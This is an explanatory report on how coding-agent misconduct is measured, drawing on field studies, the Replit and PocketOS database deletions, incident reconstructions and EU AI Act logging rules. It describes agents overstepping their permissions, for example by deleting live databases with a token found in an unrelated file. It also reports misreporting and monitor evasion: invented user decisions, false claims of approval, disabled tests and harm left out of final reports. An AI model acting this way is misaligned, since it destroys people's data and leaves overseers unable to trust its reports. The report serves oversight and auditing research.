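The estimates of human involvement are probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgments, Claude was nearly always right that nobody was involved, but it sometimes identified involvement where there was none, partly because it was confused by human-written text that the agent was only analysing. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as upper limits, although some customers may have people review the work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

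Claude also could not distinguish real actions from tests, and Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were security evaluations. The analysis left out groups with too few tool calls or customers, so it might have missed a rare kind of misconduct.

Two larger studies of coding agents did not measure how often the agents act wrongly. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026 to study the computing workload. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions examined how people use the product.

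### Why an approval is weak evidence of a check

At the time of Anthropic's autonomy study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching the agent and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more input.

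Many interruptions also had little to do with catching a bad action. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 of them. In 32%, the user was providing missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone.

In the API sample, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones.

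A log entry that reads "approved" could therefore mean that someone read and understood the command, that someone clicked without reading it, or that a setting approved it automatically. Even a careful reader may not have enough information. For example, the shop's £60 refund request did not show whose order it was.

A calculation shows how little an approval can prove. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and users approve 98% of harmless requests. If they refuse only 13.6% of dangerous ones, as the paid testers did in Anthropic's comparison with auto mode, the share of dangerous actions among the approved ones is:

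(0.001 × 0.864) / (0.001 × 0.864 + 0.999 × 0.98) = 0.088%

Before anyone reviewed the requests, the share was 0.1%. The approvals barely change it.

A log can make approvals more informative by recording whether a person or a setting gave each one, what the person saw, and how long the person took to respond. Someone who approves a long command within half a second is unlikely to have read it carefully. A long delay is weaker evidence that the user did read it, because they may have been away from the computer.

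### Faults that developers objected to

A user's objection is better evidence than an approval, because the user must have noticed something. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for objections in 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 software projects. They collected 14,789 sessions from public projects whose developers had exported their chat histories with a tool called SpecStory, and the other 5,785 from SWE-chat.

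The researchers counted a fault only if the developer corrected the agent or complained. GPT-5.4 read each session and identified 29,896 possible faults. In a second pass, it checked whether the conversation supported each one and discarded almost half, leaving 16,118. Two people reviewed 200 of these and agreed with 93% of them.

A fault could belong to more than one category, so these shares add up to more than 100%:

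| Fault | Share of the 16,118 |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or limit | 38.3% |
| Misunderstood what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.9% |

In one case, a developer wanted a minimal database change so that one column could be left empty, and the agent turned it into a full migration. Other agents treated a question about the code as permission to change it.

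In 90.5% of cases, the fault took extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust, but did not damage the project or any other system. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 faults (0.07%), or no more than one per 1,870 sessions, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of these, the agent exceeded its explicit permissions, for example by deleting work that the developer had not yet saved to the project's history.

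These results do not show that agents rarely cause serious damage, because the count omits damage that nobody noticed and damage that a developer repaired without telling the agent. The severity ratings are also rough, since GPT-5.4 agreed with the human reviewers in only 64% of the cases they checked.

Of the 1,504 faults visibly resolved during the session, the agent fixed 91.5% after the developer objected and only 3.0% on its own initiative. This gap is partly due to the study's method, which would not normally count a mistake that the agent noticed and fixed before the developer complained.

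To estimate how many cases the researchers missed, two people read 30 sessions and rated the completeness of the results at 1.77 out of 2 on average. This suggests that GPT-5.4 found most of the faults that developers objected to, but the rating does not cover faults that the developers overlooked.

The blind spot may also distort comparisons between products. Agents built into a code editor had 0.132 faults per turn, compared with 0.051 for agents that developers use from the command line. The command-line agents may have made fewer mistakes, but developers tend to give them larger tasks and may watch them less closely. When the command-line agents did cause damage, it was more likely to extend beyond the code, for example to a live website.

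The number of faults per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Agents improved, but developers may also have become less likely to check the agents' work. Among the faults developers objected to, the shares involving broken instructions and misreported work both increased.

All the sessions came from developers who were willing to publish them. Tang and colleagues warn that the sample therefore over-represents early adopters and leaves out private projects and work inside companies, where an agent may have access to customers' data.

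### Pushback and security flaws in SWE-chat

About a quarter of those sessions come from SWE-chat, a dataset that is still growing. Developers who contribute to it install a tool from Entire.io that records their sessions and links them to the code they save. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the first release, which had 6,000 sessions. By September 2026, the dataset had almost 18,000 sessions, with about 2 million tool calls from more than 700 projects. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

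The researchers had a language model classify users' messages as corrections, rejections, reports of failure or none of these. In Claude Code sessions, users sent one of the first three kinds of message in about 46% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%.

That is far higher than the 0.051 faults per turn that Tang and colleagues found for command-line agents, even though most of their command-line sessions came from an earlier version of SWE-chat. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Tang and colleagues could count several complaints about the same problem as one fault, and they discarded cases without clear evidence. Pushback can also be a normal part of the work, such as when a user sees the first version of a page and asks for something different.

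Results from SWE-chat also depend on when the researchers calculated them. In the first release, 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the saved project, compared with 59% in September. Better agents, different users and changes to the analysis could all have contributed to the increase.

Average success scores can also be too high if abandoned sessions are missing from the data. A language model rated the success of each recorded session from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions had been abandoned and were missing, and each deserved a score of zero, the average would be 58.6.

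The study also used a program called Semgrep to scan the code before and after each change for known kinds of security flaw, so this part of the study did not depend on users noticing flaws. The scans found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines when agents wrote more than 99% of the saved code, 0.15 when people and agents shared the work, and 0.12 when people wrote all the code.

Users pushed back about equally often in all three kinds of session. If their objections reliably reflected security flaws, they should have objected more where the agents wrote nearly everything. This suggests that frequent objections do not mean users are catching the serious problems, although the comparison is imperfect because people may use agents for different work in each kind of session and Semgrep can raise false alarms.

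### Severe cases with or without an objection

Transluce, the maker of Docent, also used SWE-chat, but judged the agents' actions whether or not anyone complained. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and Transluce's own work. Transluce looked for overselling, in which an agent gives a misleadingly positive account of its work, and monitor evasion, in which it weakens a check on its work without the user's permission.

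In SWE-chat, Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. Some agents added changes to a project's main version without authorisation. Others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, or wrote that they should not disable a test and then disabled it.

A case counted as severe if it had serious consequences or was flagrant. In one flagrant case, an agent was supposed to ask the user about a series of design decisions and record the answers. The tool for asking questions was broken, and all 16 answers came back empty. The agent invented the user's choices and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as final. The user found out only when the agent presented a summary of the decisions.

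In a milder case, an agent reported that it had verified a new menu link on a page it could not see without logging in. Transluce counted this as overselling, but not as severe, because the agent had written the code for the link and had good reason to expect it to work.

The share of reports found to contain unfaithful claims depends heavily on how severe a claim must be to count. Yang, He and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 37% of the SWE-chat reports they examined, but they also counted less severe ones.

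Transluce wanted above all to avoid false alarms. Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions using detailed criteria, which the researchers had revised after reading cases it marked as severe. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against the severe verdicts and used the disagreements to improve the criteria. If the judge had wrongly marked 1% of acceptable sessions as severe, about half of the reported cases would have been mistakes.

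Checking only severe verdicts can't reveal severe cases that the judge missed. The judge was also often evaluating work by models related to it, since most of SWE-chat comes from Claude Code.

Transluce's method can find cases that a study based on user objections would miss, such as a disabled test that the user never learned about. Transluce and Tang and colleagues both used SWE-chat, so researchers could compare their labels for the same sessions and calculate how many of the severe cases users objected to. This would directly estimate how much users overlook, at least among developers who publish their sessions.

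### What each study counted

| Observed | Observer | What it counted | Estimate of missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents used by OpenAI's employees | OpenAI | Alerts, by severity | None from unflagged runs; compared alerts with employee reports |
| Long-running model inside OpenAI | OpenAI | Unwanted actions in replays of known cases | For known cases only, without figures |
| Claude Code users and API customers | Anthropic | Apparent risk, safeguards, approvals and interruptions | Not applicable, because it did not count bad actions |
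| GitHub Copilot users | Liu and colleagues | Computing workload | Not applicable, because it did not count bad actions |
| Developers who published their sessions | Tang and colleagues | Faults that developers objected to | For objections in 30 sessions, but not for unnoticed faults |
| Developers in SWE-chat | Baumann and colleagues | Pushback, interruptions, surviving code and security flaws | Calculated the possible effect of missing sessions, but not of unnoticed faults |
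| Developers in SWE-chat and Transluce's own staff | Transluce | Overselling and monitor evasion | Checks aimed mainly at false alarms |

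## What incident reports and their reconstructions show

An incident report starts from damage that somebody noticed and works back to the run that caused it. Such reports describe some of the worst known actions by deployed agents, including two cases in which a coding agent destroyed a company's live database. Victims, suppliers or journalists usually write the reports, and few publish a log.

### The Replit agent and the empty database

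In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was using an agent from Replit to build an app around a database of business contacts. He posted about the work daily on social media. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin complained on July 18 that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. He had also ordered a code freeze, a period in which the agent was not to change anything.

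Lemkin then returned to the project and found the records gone. The agent first wrote that something seemed to have cleared the database since the last session. It later wrote that it had seen the empty database, "panicked" and run a database command without permission. SaaStr lost the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had not realised that the agent's development work and the live app shared one database.

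The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and could not restore any of them. But Replit's rollback feature worked, as Lemkin reported on July 19. SaaStr believes the agent's false claim nearly prevented the recovery. Four days later, Hackaday (2025) was still reporting that everything was lost.

The public evidence is mainly Lemkin's screenshots and a statement by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who confirmed that the agent had deleted live data. The Stack points out that Lemkin published neither the exact prompts nor the full sequence of events, and doubts that a quickly built trial project counts as a live business system.

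It is also unclear which command deleted the data. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes messages in which the agent found the database empty before it ran the command it blamed for the loss. An earlier command may have emptied the database, or the agent may have described the events in the wrong order. A timestamped log of database commands could show which happened.

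### The nine-second deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this order of events:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment when it ran into a mismatched login credential.
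2. It searched for an API token, a code that lets a program use an online service, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web addresses.
3. It used the token to tell Railway, the company that hosted the database, to delete a storage volume.
4. Railway carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and the backups disappeared with it.

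Crane does not say how he noticed the deletion, but he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the same deletion command, so the evidence for what the agent did is stronger than in the Replit case. Railway says it has since recovered all the data. It keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, but the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out such a deletion.

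Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway had not made the choice obvious. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, PocketOS was using the agent on live systems, whereas Crane describes a task in staging. Both accounts may be partly right, since the task was in staging but the token also worked on the live database. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab published a full log of the run.

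### Why a confession is not testimony

Lemkin and Crane each asked the agent they had used to explain its actions. Replit's agent wrote that it had made a "catastrophic error in judgment" and rated the damage 95 out of 100. In a reply that Crane called "the agent on the record, in writing", Cursor's agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

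The model generated each confession as new text, based on the conversation so far and the user's question. The conversation usually includes the earlier tool calls and the user's rules, so the model can work out which rule a command broke. But the conversation does not include the internal processing that produced the command. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models generate explanations the same way they generate any other output, without access to the process that produced the output they are explaining.

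The agent's statement "I guessed" may therefore be an inference rather than a memory. Anyone who knew that the task was in staging and that the agent had deleted a live volume could have given the same explanation. A note the agent wrote before the deletion would be better evidence, although an agent's written reasoning can be misleading too.

The user's questions also influence the agent's answer. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes Lemkin asking, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" Sean Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, notes that Lemkin also asked for a grovelling apology letter. The blog AI Weirdness showed that an apology proves little by asking ChatGPT to revisit advice it had never given, to hire a giraffe as chief executive.

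A model's explanations can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that they help predict what the model will do. An investigator can check the claims in an agent's confession against the log, but can't use the confession in place of the log.

### How ROGUE-AI rebuilds an incident

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested whether the causes named in incident reports can produce the reported harm. Their system, ROGUE-AI, uses language models to collect reports and rebuild the incidents offline, then runs current models in the rebuilt settings.

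| Stage | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Found in web searches, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 | 253 |
| Confirmed by a more detailed source | 244 |
| Suitable for rebuilding, mainly because an action the agent chose had caused the harm | 199 |
| Rebuilt | 96 |

Even among the 244 confirmed reports, 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Two more contradicted their sources. One report's headline attributed the deletion of a season of a Swedish television show to an AI agent, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

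The researchers sorted the 199 suitable incidents into 38 types and rebuilt a selection, starting with the one or two best-documented cases of each type and adding others later. This produced 108 rebuilds of 96 incidents.

Each reconstruction has a version with the incident's suspected cause, and nearly all have a control version without it. In the Replit reconstruction, the agent has to fix a search function during a code freeze. The project's tests use the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its fix erases 1,206 records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. After each run, a program checks whether the records still exist.

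Five current models ran each version three times. They caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the suspected cause, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control runs. These rates do not apply to everyday work, because the researchers put a known hazard in every run except the controls.

In the Replit rebuild, the agents erased the records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs. Results varied greatly by model, and GPT-5.6-luna erased nothing in 60 further runs. This supports the claim that a shared database can lead to such a loss. It does not show what happened to Lemkin's data, because the agents in the rebuild erased the records by running tests, whereas Replit's agent blamed a different command.

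Wang and colleagues did not use the agents' own accounts as evidence. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49.

### The same incidents in Codex and Claude Code

The researchers used their own simple harness for all these runs, so they repeated ten of the rebuilds with two products, Codex and Claude Code. All ten involved destructive actions. Each product ran all ten three times, without asking anyone for approval.

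Both products repeated one of the ten incidents in all three runs and never repeated the other nine. In that incident, a user's files were in Apple's iCloud, and the computer held only empty placeholders. The agent copied the placeholders to a new folder, then deleted the originals. In the reconstruction of the Replit incident, both products stopped to ask for permission.

Each product caused harm in three of 30 runs. In the researchers' harness, the same models caused harm in three and four of 30 runs, so the harness does not seem to have inflated the rate of harm. However, the comparison covers only ten rebuilds and two products.

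### What a failure to reproduce means

In 51 of the 108 rebuilds, none of the five models caused the reported harm. Most of those 51 rebuilds had 15 runs, and 15 harmless runs are compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 20%.

The researchers then tried to find out why. In 23 of the 51 incidents, older or weaker models caused the harm without any changes to the rebuild. In one of these, the small model Llama-3.1-8B repeated an agent's mistaken transfer of $441,000 in cryptocurrency. In another 16, the harm occurred after the researchers changed the rebuild, for example by giving the agent more time or adding a product detail that the report had left out.

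In 12 of the 108 rebuilds, no model caused the harm. The study's headline figure of 89% of rebuilds reproducing the harm includes results from the older models and the repaired versions. The five current models reproduced it in 57 rebuilds, or 53%.

An incident that can't be reproduced may still have happened. Newer models may no longer make the mistake, the rebuild may lack something important, or the report may be wrong about the cause. Seven of the last 12 rebuilds concerned destructive actions or cloud services. Their reports included the harmful command but little of the conversation before it, which a log would have supplied.

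The result can also depend on which model builds the test. When a different model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, the overall harm rates were similar, but only six of the 11 had the same result in both versions, meaning the incident recurred in both or in neither.

Some incidents are too large to rebuild completely. In the break-in at Hugging Face, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used a message board that nobody had assigned to them, and 700 of them joined the attack. Wang and colleagues rebuilt only the first step. They ran 70 agents, gave 35 of them a task they could not finish, and listed a message board in the settings. Of those 35, 11 asked for help on the board, but the test could not show whether any would have gone on to attack another company.

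### From ordinary errors to unsafe actions

By the agents' accounts, both database losses began with an ordinary problem, an empty database in one case and a mismatched credential in the other. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to such problems. They gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file, but made sure the file was missing, protected or temporarily unavailable.

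In 1,297 of the study's 2,000 runs with an error (64.9%), the agent took at least one action rated medium or high risk. The 406 successful runs without an error contained only one such action. The 64.9% rate is high partly because it covers only runs with an error and many of the agents had broad permissions. A language model rated the actions, and a second model agreed with it on whether a run contained unsafe behaviour in 82% of the runs compared.

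In one run, a website refused an agent's requests for a dataset because there had been too many. The agent found the site owner's résumé through another service, took the email address from it, and emailed the owner to ask for the data. The email tool was simulated, so nobody received the message.

Agents omitted 41% of the unsafe actions they completed from their final reports. A user who received the right file would have had little reason to look for those actions.

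One error during the preparations had real consequences. An agent could not find a text file on a researcher's website, so it searched the researcher's public code and read every text file there. One file was a safety test containing requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. OpenAI blocked the account, and university administrators and campus security eventually became involved. If the files had been harmless, the search would probably have gone unnoticed.

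### What incident databases leave out

Several organisations collect reports like these. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists five reports on the Replit deletion. Its *Railway API* page lists three on the PocketOS deletion and mentions the recovery. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), dated April 27, includes an AI-generated summary that reports significant data loss and the deletion of all backups. Railway says it recovered all of the data, so readers should check such entries against other accounts.

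A single well-documented incident can show that a failure is possible. In the PocketOS incident, an agent used a token that somebody had created for another purpose, and any company can check whether its own agents could do the same. Experiments had already produced similar out-of-scope actions, but this incident showed how one could leave real rental firms without their recent bookings.

Incident reports can't show how often agent runs go wrong, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how many runs took place. Wang and colleagues found 63 suitable incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026, an increase from about 5 to 14 a month. If the use of agents grew faster than that and people reported the same share of incidents, the risk per run fell. The increase could also be due to journalists taking more interest in the subject.

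Who looks for incidents affects which ones a collection contains. An attacker was involved in 55% of the 199 incidents, but in only 14% of the 72 that caused harm in real use. Most of the other incidents were demonstrations by security researchers, who look for attacks. Products from Anthropic and OpenAI appeared most often, but these companies have many users and publish some of their own incidents. A company that discloses less could have fewer recorded incidents even if its product is worse.

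Harm in real use is also more likely to become public if it is visible, sudden and severe. Data loss was the most common kind, in 32 of the 72 incidents, and an empty database is hard to overlook. Lemkin and Crane wrote publicly about their losses, and Crane invited reporters to get in touch. Other victims may contact only the supplier. On April 13, 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a database volume and asked for help in a support thread called *Postgress volume lost*. An employee replied that deletions through the API were permanent. It is unclear from the thread whether a person or an agent had sent the command.

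Quiet errors, such as a wrong figure in a spreadsheet or the shop's £60 refund to a stranger, will rarely appear in any collection of incident reports. Suppose half of all database deletions become public, but only one wrong refund in 100,000 does. A collection with 50 deletions and five wrong refunds would represent 100 actual deletions and 500,000 actual wrong refunds. Wrong refunds would appear to be a tenth as common as deletions when they were really 5,000 times as common.

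## Who must keep agent logs and who may see them

Companies hold the logs needed to find errors that incident reports miss, like the shop's £60 refund. The European Union's AI Act will require logs from some AI systems, but in July 2026 the EU postponed that requirement until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Four duties in the AI Act

The Act gives separate duties to providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it in their work. A company that builds its own agent can be both. The logging rules cover only systems the Act defines as high-risk.

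| Article | Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, report serious incidents, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
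| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale | August 2026, with little effect before December 2027 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to set the new dates, partly because technical standards were late. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need a safety assessment.

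*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) mostly describes what a log is for. The log must help identify risky situations and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

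For other high-risk agents, the article does not say whether the log must include each tool call's inputs or a field for approvals. A company might argue that the tool's name and the time are enough, and a regulator might reply that such a log can't reveal most risks. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even a log with inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough where people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear delegation or from supervision that nobody carried out. This is the researchers' interpretation of the law, and no court has settled the question.

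The duty to keep logs applies only "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to the legal text in activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. Other laws, especially on data protection, can override both articles, so six months is not a guaranteed minimum for keeping logs.

Deployers have to monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions. If they find that it may endanger health, safety or people's rights, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

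Under Article 72, providers must gather data throughout an AI system's life, including from deployers, and examine how the system interacts with other AI systems where relevant. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* did not postpone this article, but the monitoring is meant to check requirements that don't apply until December 2027. The European Commission no longer has to issue a binding template for monitoring plans, according to the law firm Steptoe. It must still publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, according to the Commission's *Article 72*, three months before the first providers need it.

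A company could comply with all four articles without anyone outside it learning how often its system acts wrongly.

### Which agents the duties reach

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the ordinary rules for AI systems apply to them, though the Commission calls its views on agents preliminary. The Act's transparency rules have applied to agents that deal with people since August 2026, but its logging duties depend on whether the agent is high-risk.

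The law firm Cuatrecasas gives employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of high-risk fields in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk. The shop's agent, which changes orders and pays refunds, probably would not, even if the shop operated in the EU. A coding agent sold only for programming probably would not either, so the logging duties might not have covered the agents that deleted the databases at SaaStr and PocketOS.

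General-purpose agents are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed the agent sorting CVs. This could bring many office agents under the logging rules, but the guidelines are still a draft and will not be binding even when final.

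A deployer can also take on a provider's duties by changing a system's purpose. If the shop used its customer service agent to rank job applicants, it would have to meet the provider's requirements as well as its own.

The Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. Companies often replace the model inside an agent, and it is unclear whether that alone would count as a significant change. If it doesn't count, an agent launched in November 2027 could run for years without a log that meets Article 12.

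### Standards and voluntary guidance

Technical standards could supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. ISO/IEC 24970 is a draft international standard on logging in AI systems. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* describes it as a set of common requirements and an information model for use with a risk management system. Another draft, prEN 18229-1, is the European logging standard for the AI Act.

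*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard provides the technical specification and the European one links it to the law. A company that follows the European standard could then be presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act.

In June 2026, the international standard was in its final draft and the European one was out for comment. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date for the European standard. That would leave companies about six months to adopt it before the first logging duties apply.

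Voluntary guidance is more specific about agents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* after a meeting in Singapore in May, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on agents defines auditability as the ability of authorised parties to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. It divides the work as follows:

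- **Developers** build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outputs, results and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. They also give users a way to inspect what the agent did.
- **Deployers** adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs from tampering, and set up alerts.
- **Whoever runs the orchestration layer**, the software that passes work between agents, keeps the records consistent across agents and organisations.

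This division makes sense for the shop, because a supplier can't know that the shop requires staff to approve refunds, and the shop may be unable to add a field that the supplier's software doesn't support. The advice to log reasoning is harder to follow, because many logs contain only summaries of it, and even the full text may not explain what the agent did.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a system's decisions. Article 12 is less demanding. It requires automatic recording and a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose, but does not mention tampering. In China, a national standards committee asks operators of large models, in its framework, to log system and user activity.

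In the United States, NIST has asked for information on the security of AI agents and plans to publish reports on security controls for AI systems. Bengio and colleagues cite this work because it addresses the risks of several agents acting together. They do not cite it for any rule on what a log must contain.

### What is known about practice

Most of Bengio and colleagues' examples are companies' own proposals and product features. Alibaba Cloud, for instance, records when anyone creates, changes or retrieves a credential. These examples show that a practice is feasible, but not how many companies have adopted it.

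Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources published between 2023 and 2026. They judged that few documented deployments reliably make every important action traceable to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards. Because they reviewed literature rather than surveying companies, their judgement can't be turned into a percentage. Companies that have published nothing about their agents could be doing better or worse.

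Keeping a log also doesn't mean anyone reads it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some results from monitoring their own agents, but companies that choose to publish may not be typical.

### What a full log reveals about people

An auditor checking the shop's refund needs the customer's request, the order numbers and the name of anyone who approved the payment. Across a million runs, the same log would hold home addresses, complaints, and perhaps passwords that customers typed by mistake. Bengio and colleagues report Google's warning that logs can become a target for attackers.

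Logs also record employees' conduct. The time a person takes to approve a command helps an auditor judge whether they read it, but a manager could use the same figure to rank staff by speed. Article 26 requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but it does not specify which managers may read the logs.

Deleting logs early reduces these risks but can distort a measured rate. Suppose the shop's agent has 500 bad runs among a million in a year, 400 of them before the shop fixes a fault in July. If the shop deletes logs after six months, an audit at the end of the year will cover only 500,000 runs, 100 of them bad, and will report a rate of 0.02% when the rate for the full year was 0.05%.

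The shop could instead keep a random 1% of each month's runs for longer and delete the rest. It could still make an annual estimate while holding far fewer people's data. The estimate would be imprecise, though, because the sample would contain only about five of the 500 bad runs. If a customer complained about a run after the other logs had been deleted, there would be a 99% chance that the log of that run was gone.

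**Redaction** removes sensitive details from the log. If the shop blanked out all order numbers, nobody could see that the agent had refunded the wrong order. It would work better to replace each number with the same code every time it appears. The auditor could then see that the refund went to an order the customer had never mentioned, but not that the two order numbers differed by one digit. Someone would still have to keep the key that links codes to orders, and a customer's own words could identify them even without the key.

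**Restricted access** keeps the full log but limits who can read it. This preserves the most evidence for auditors who have access. But other people cannot repeat the audit and have to trust the company's choice of auditor. The data also remains in one place, where an attacker could steal it.

In **aggregate analysis**, a program reads the logs and people see only totals or groups. Anthropic's study of nearly a million tool calls worked this way and left out small groups. A similar limit would hide the shop's single refund to a stranger. This method is therefore better for measuring common behaviour than for finding rare harm, unless a trusted reviewer can open a few of the original runs.

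**Recording only consequential actions** requires the shop to decide in advance which actions matter. It would surely log refunds, but might leave out searches, like the one that turned up a database password in old commands, and failed calls, like the attempted change to the lamp order. A reasonable compromise is to keep a short entry for every action, the full contents of risky ones, and a random sample of complete runs to check whether the shop chose the right actions to record in full.

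### Who can see the shop's records

Suppose another company supplies the shop's agent. Each party would see a different part of what happened.

| Party | What it can normally see | How it might learn more |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's supplier | What passes through its own service | Ask the shop for data |
| Shop | Its order database, and the agent's log if the supplier provides it | Ask the supplier or the card company |
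| Customer | The conversation and final report | Ask the shop, or use a record of actions if the product has one |
| Stranger who received £60 | A payment on a card statement | Ask the shop what data it holds on them |
| Regulator | Public information and complaints | Demand records where the law allows |
| Outside researcher | What companies and users publish | Ask for access, which the company can refuse |

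OpenAI has proposed giving users a ledger of an agent's actions, which they could check without having to approve every step. In the shop, a ledger would show the customer a refund they had not asked for, so they might report it. But if it listed the order number and product, it would also reveal part of a stranger's purchase. The shop would have to hide those details while still showing that a refund took place.

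The stranger has the least chance of finding out what happened. EU and UK data protection law lets people request the personal data a company holds about them, but the stranger would first have to realise that the shop was involved. The AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but this notice doesn't include the system's log, and the shop's agent probably isn't high-risk anyway.

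Regulators have much stronger powers over the systems the Act covers. The 2026 amendments let the AI Office, part of the European Commission, inspect the premises of companies it supervises directly, copy their records and question their staff. It can also order a company to retain documents, which could stop routine deletion during an investigation but could not recover logs already deleted. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as anti-discrimination bodies, can obtain records kept under the Act through the national authorities that enforce it.

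Researchers benefit less. The AI Office can appoint outside experts and auditors, but may use the information it collects only to apply the Act. It must publish its decisions on violations, including the company's name and any penalty, but these decisions, like incident reports, would not show how often agents go wrong.

### Records with no complete holder

Even a party with full access to its own records may know only part of what happened. At PocketOS, one company made the coding agent, another made the model, a third hosted the database, and PocketOS set the task. The host could confirm the deletion command, but that did not explain why the agent had sent it.

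Under the AI Act, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control, but neither has a clear duty to combine everyone's records into one. A company that only supplies a tool, such as a card company or a database host, may be neither a provider nor a deployer of the agent. Bengio and colleagues give the task of keeping records consistent to whoever runs the orchestration layer. This works if there is only one such operator, but one company's agent may hand work to another company's agent, which has its own operator.

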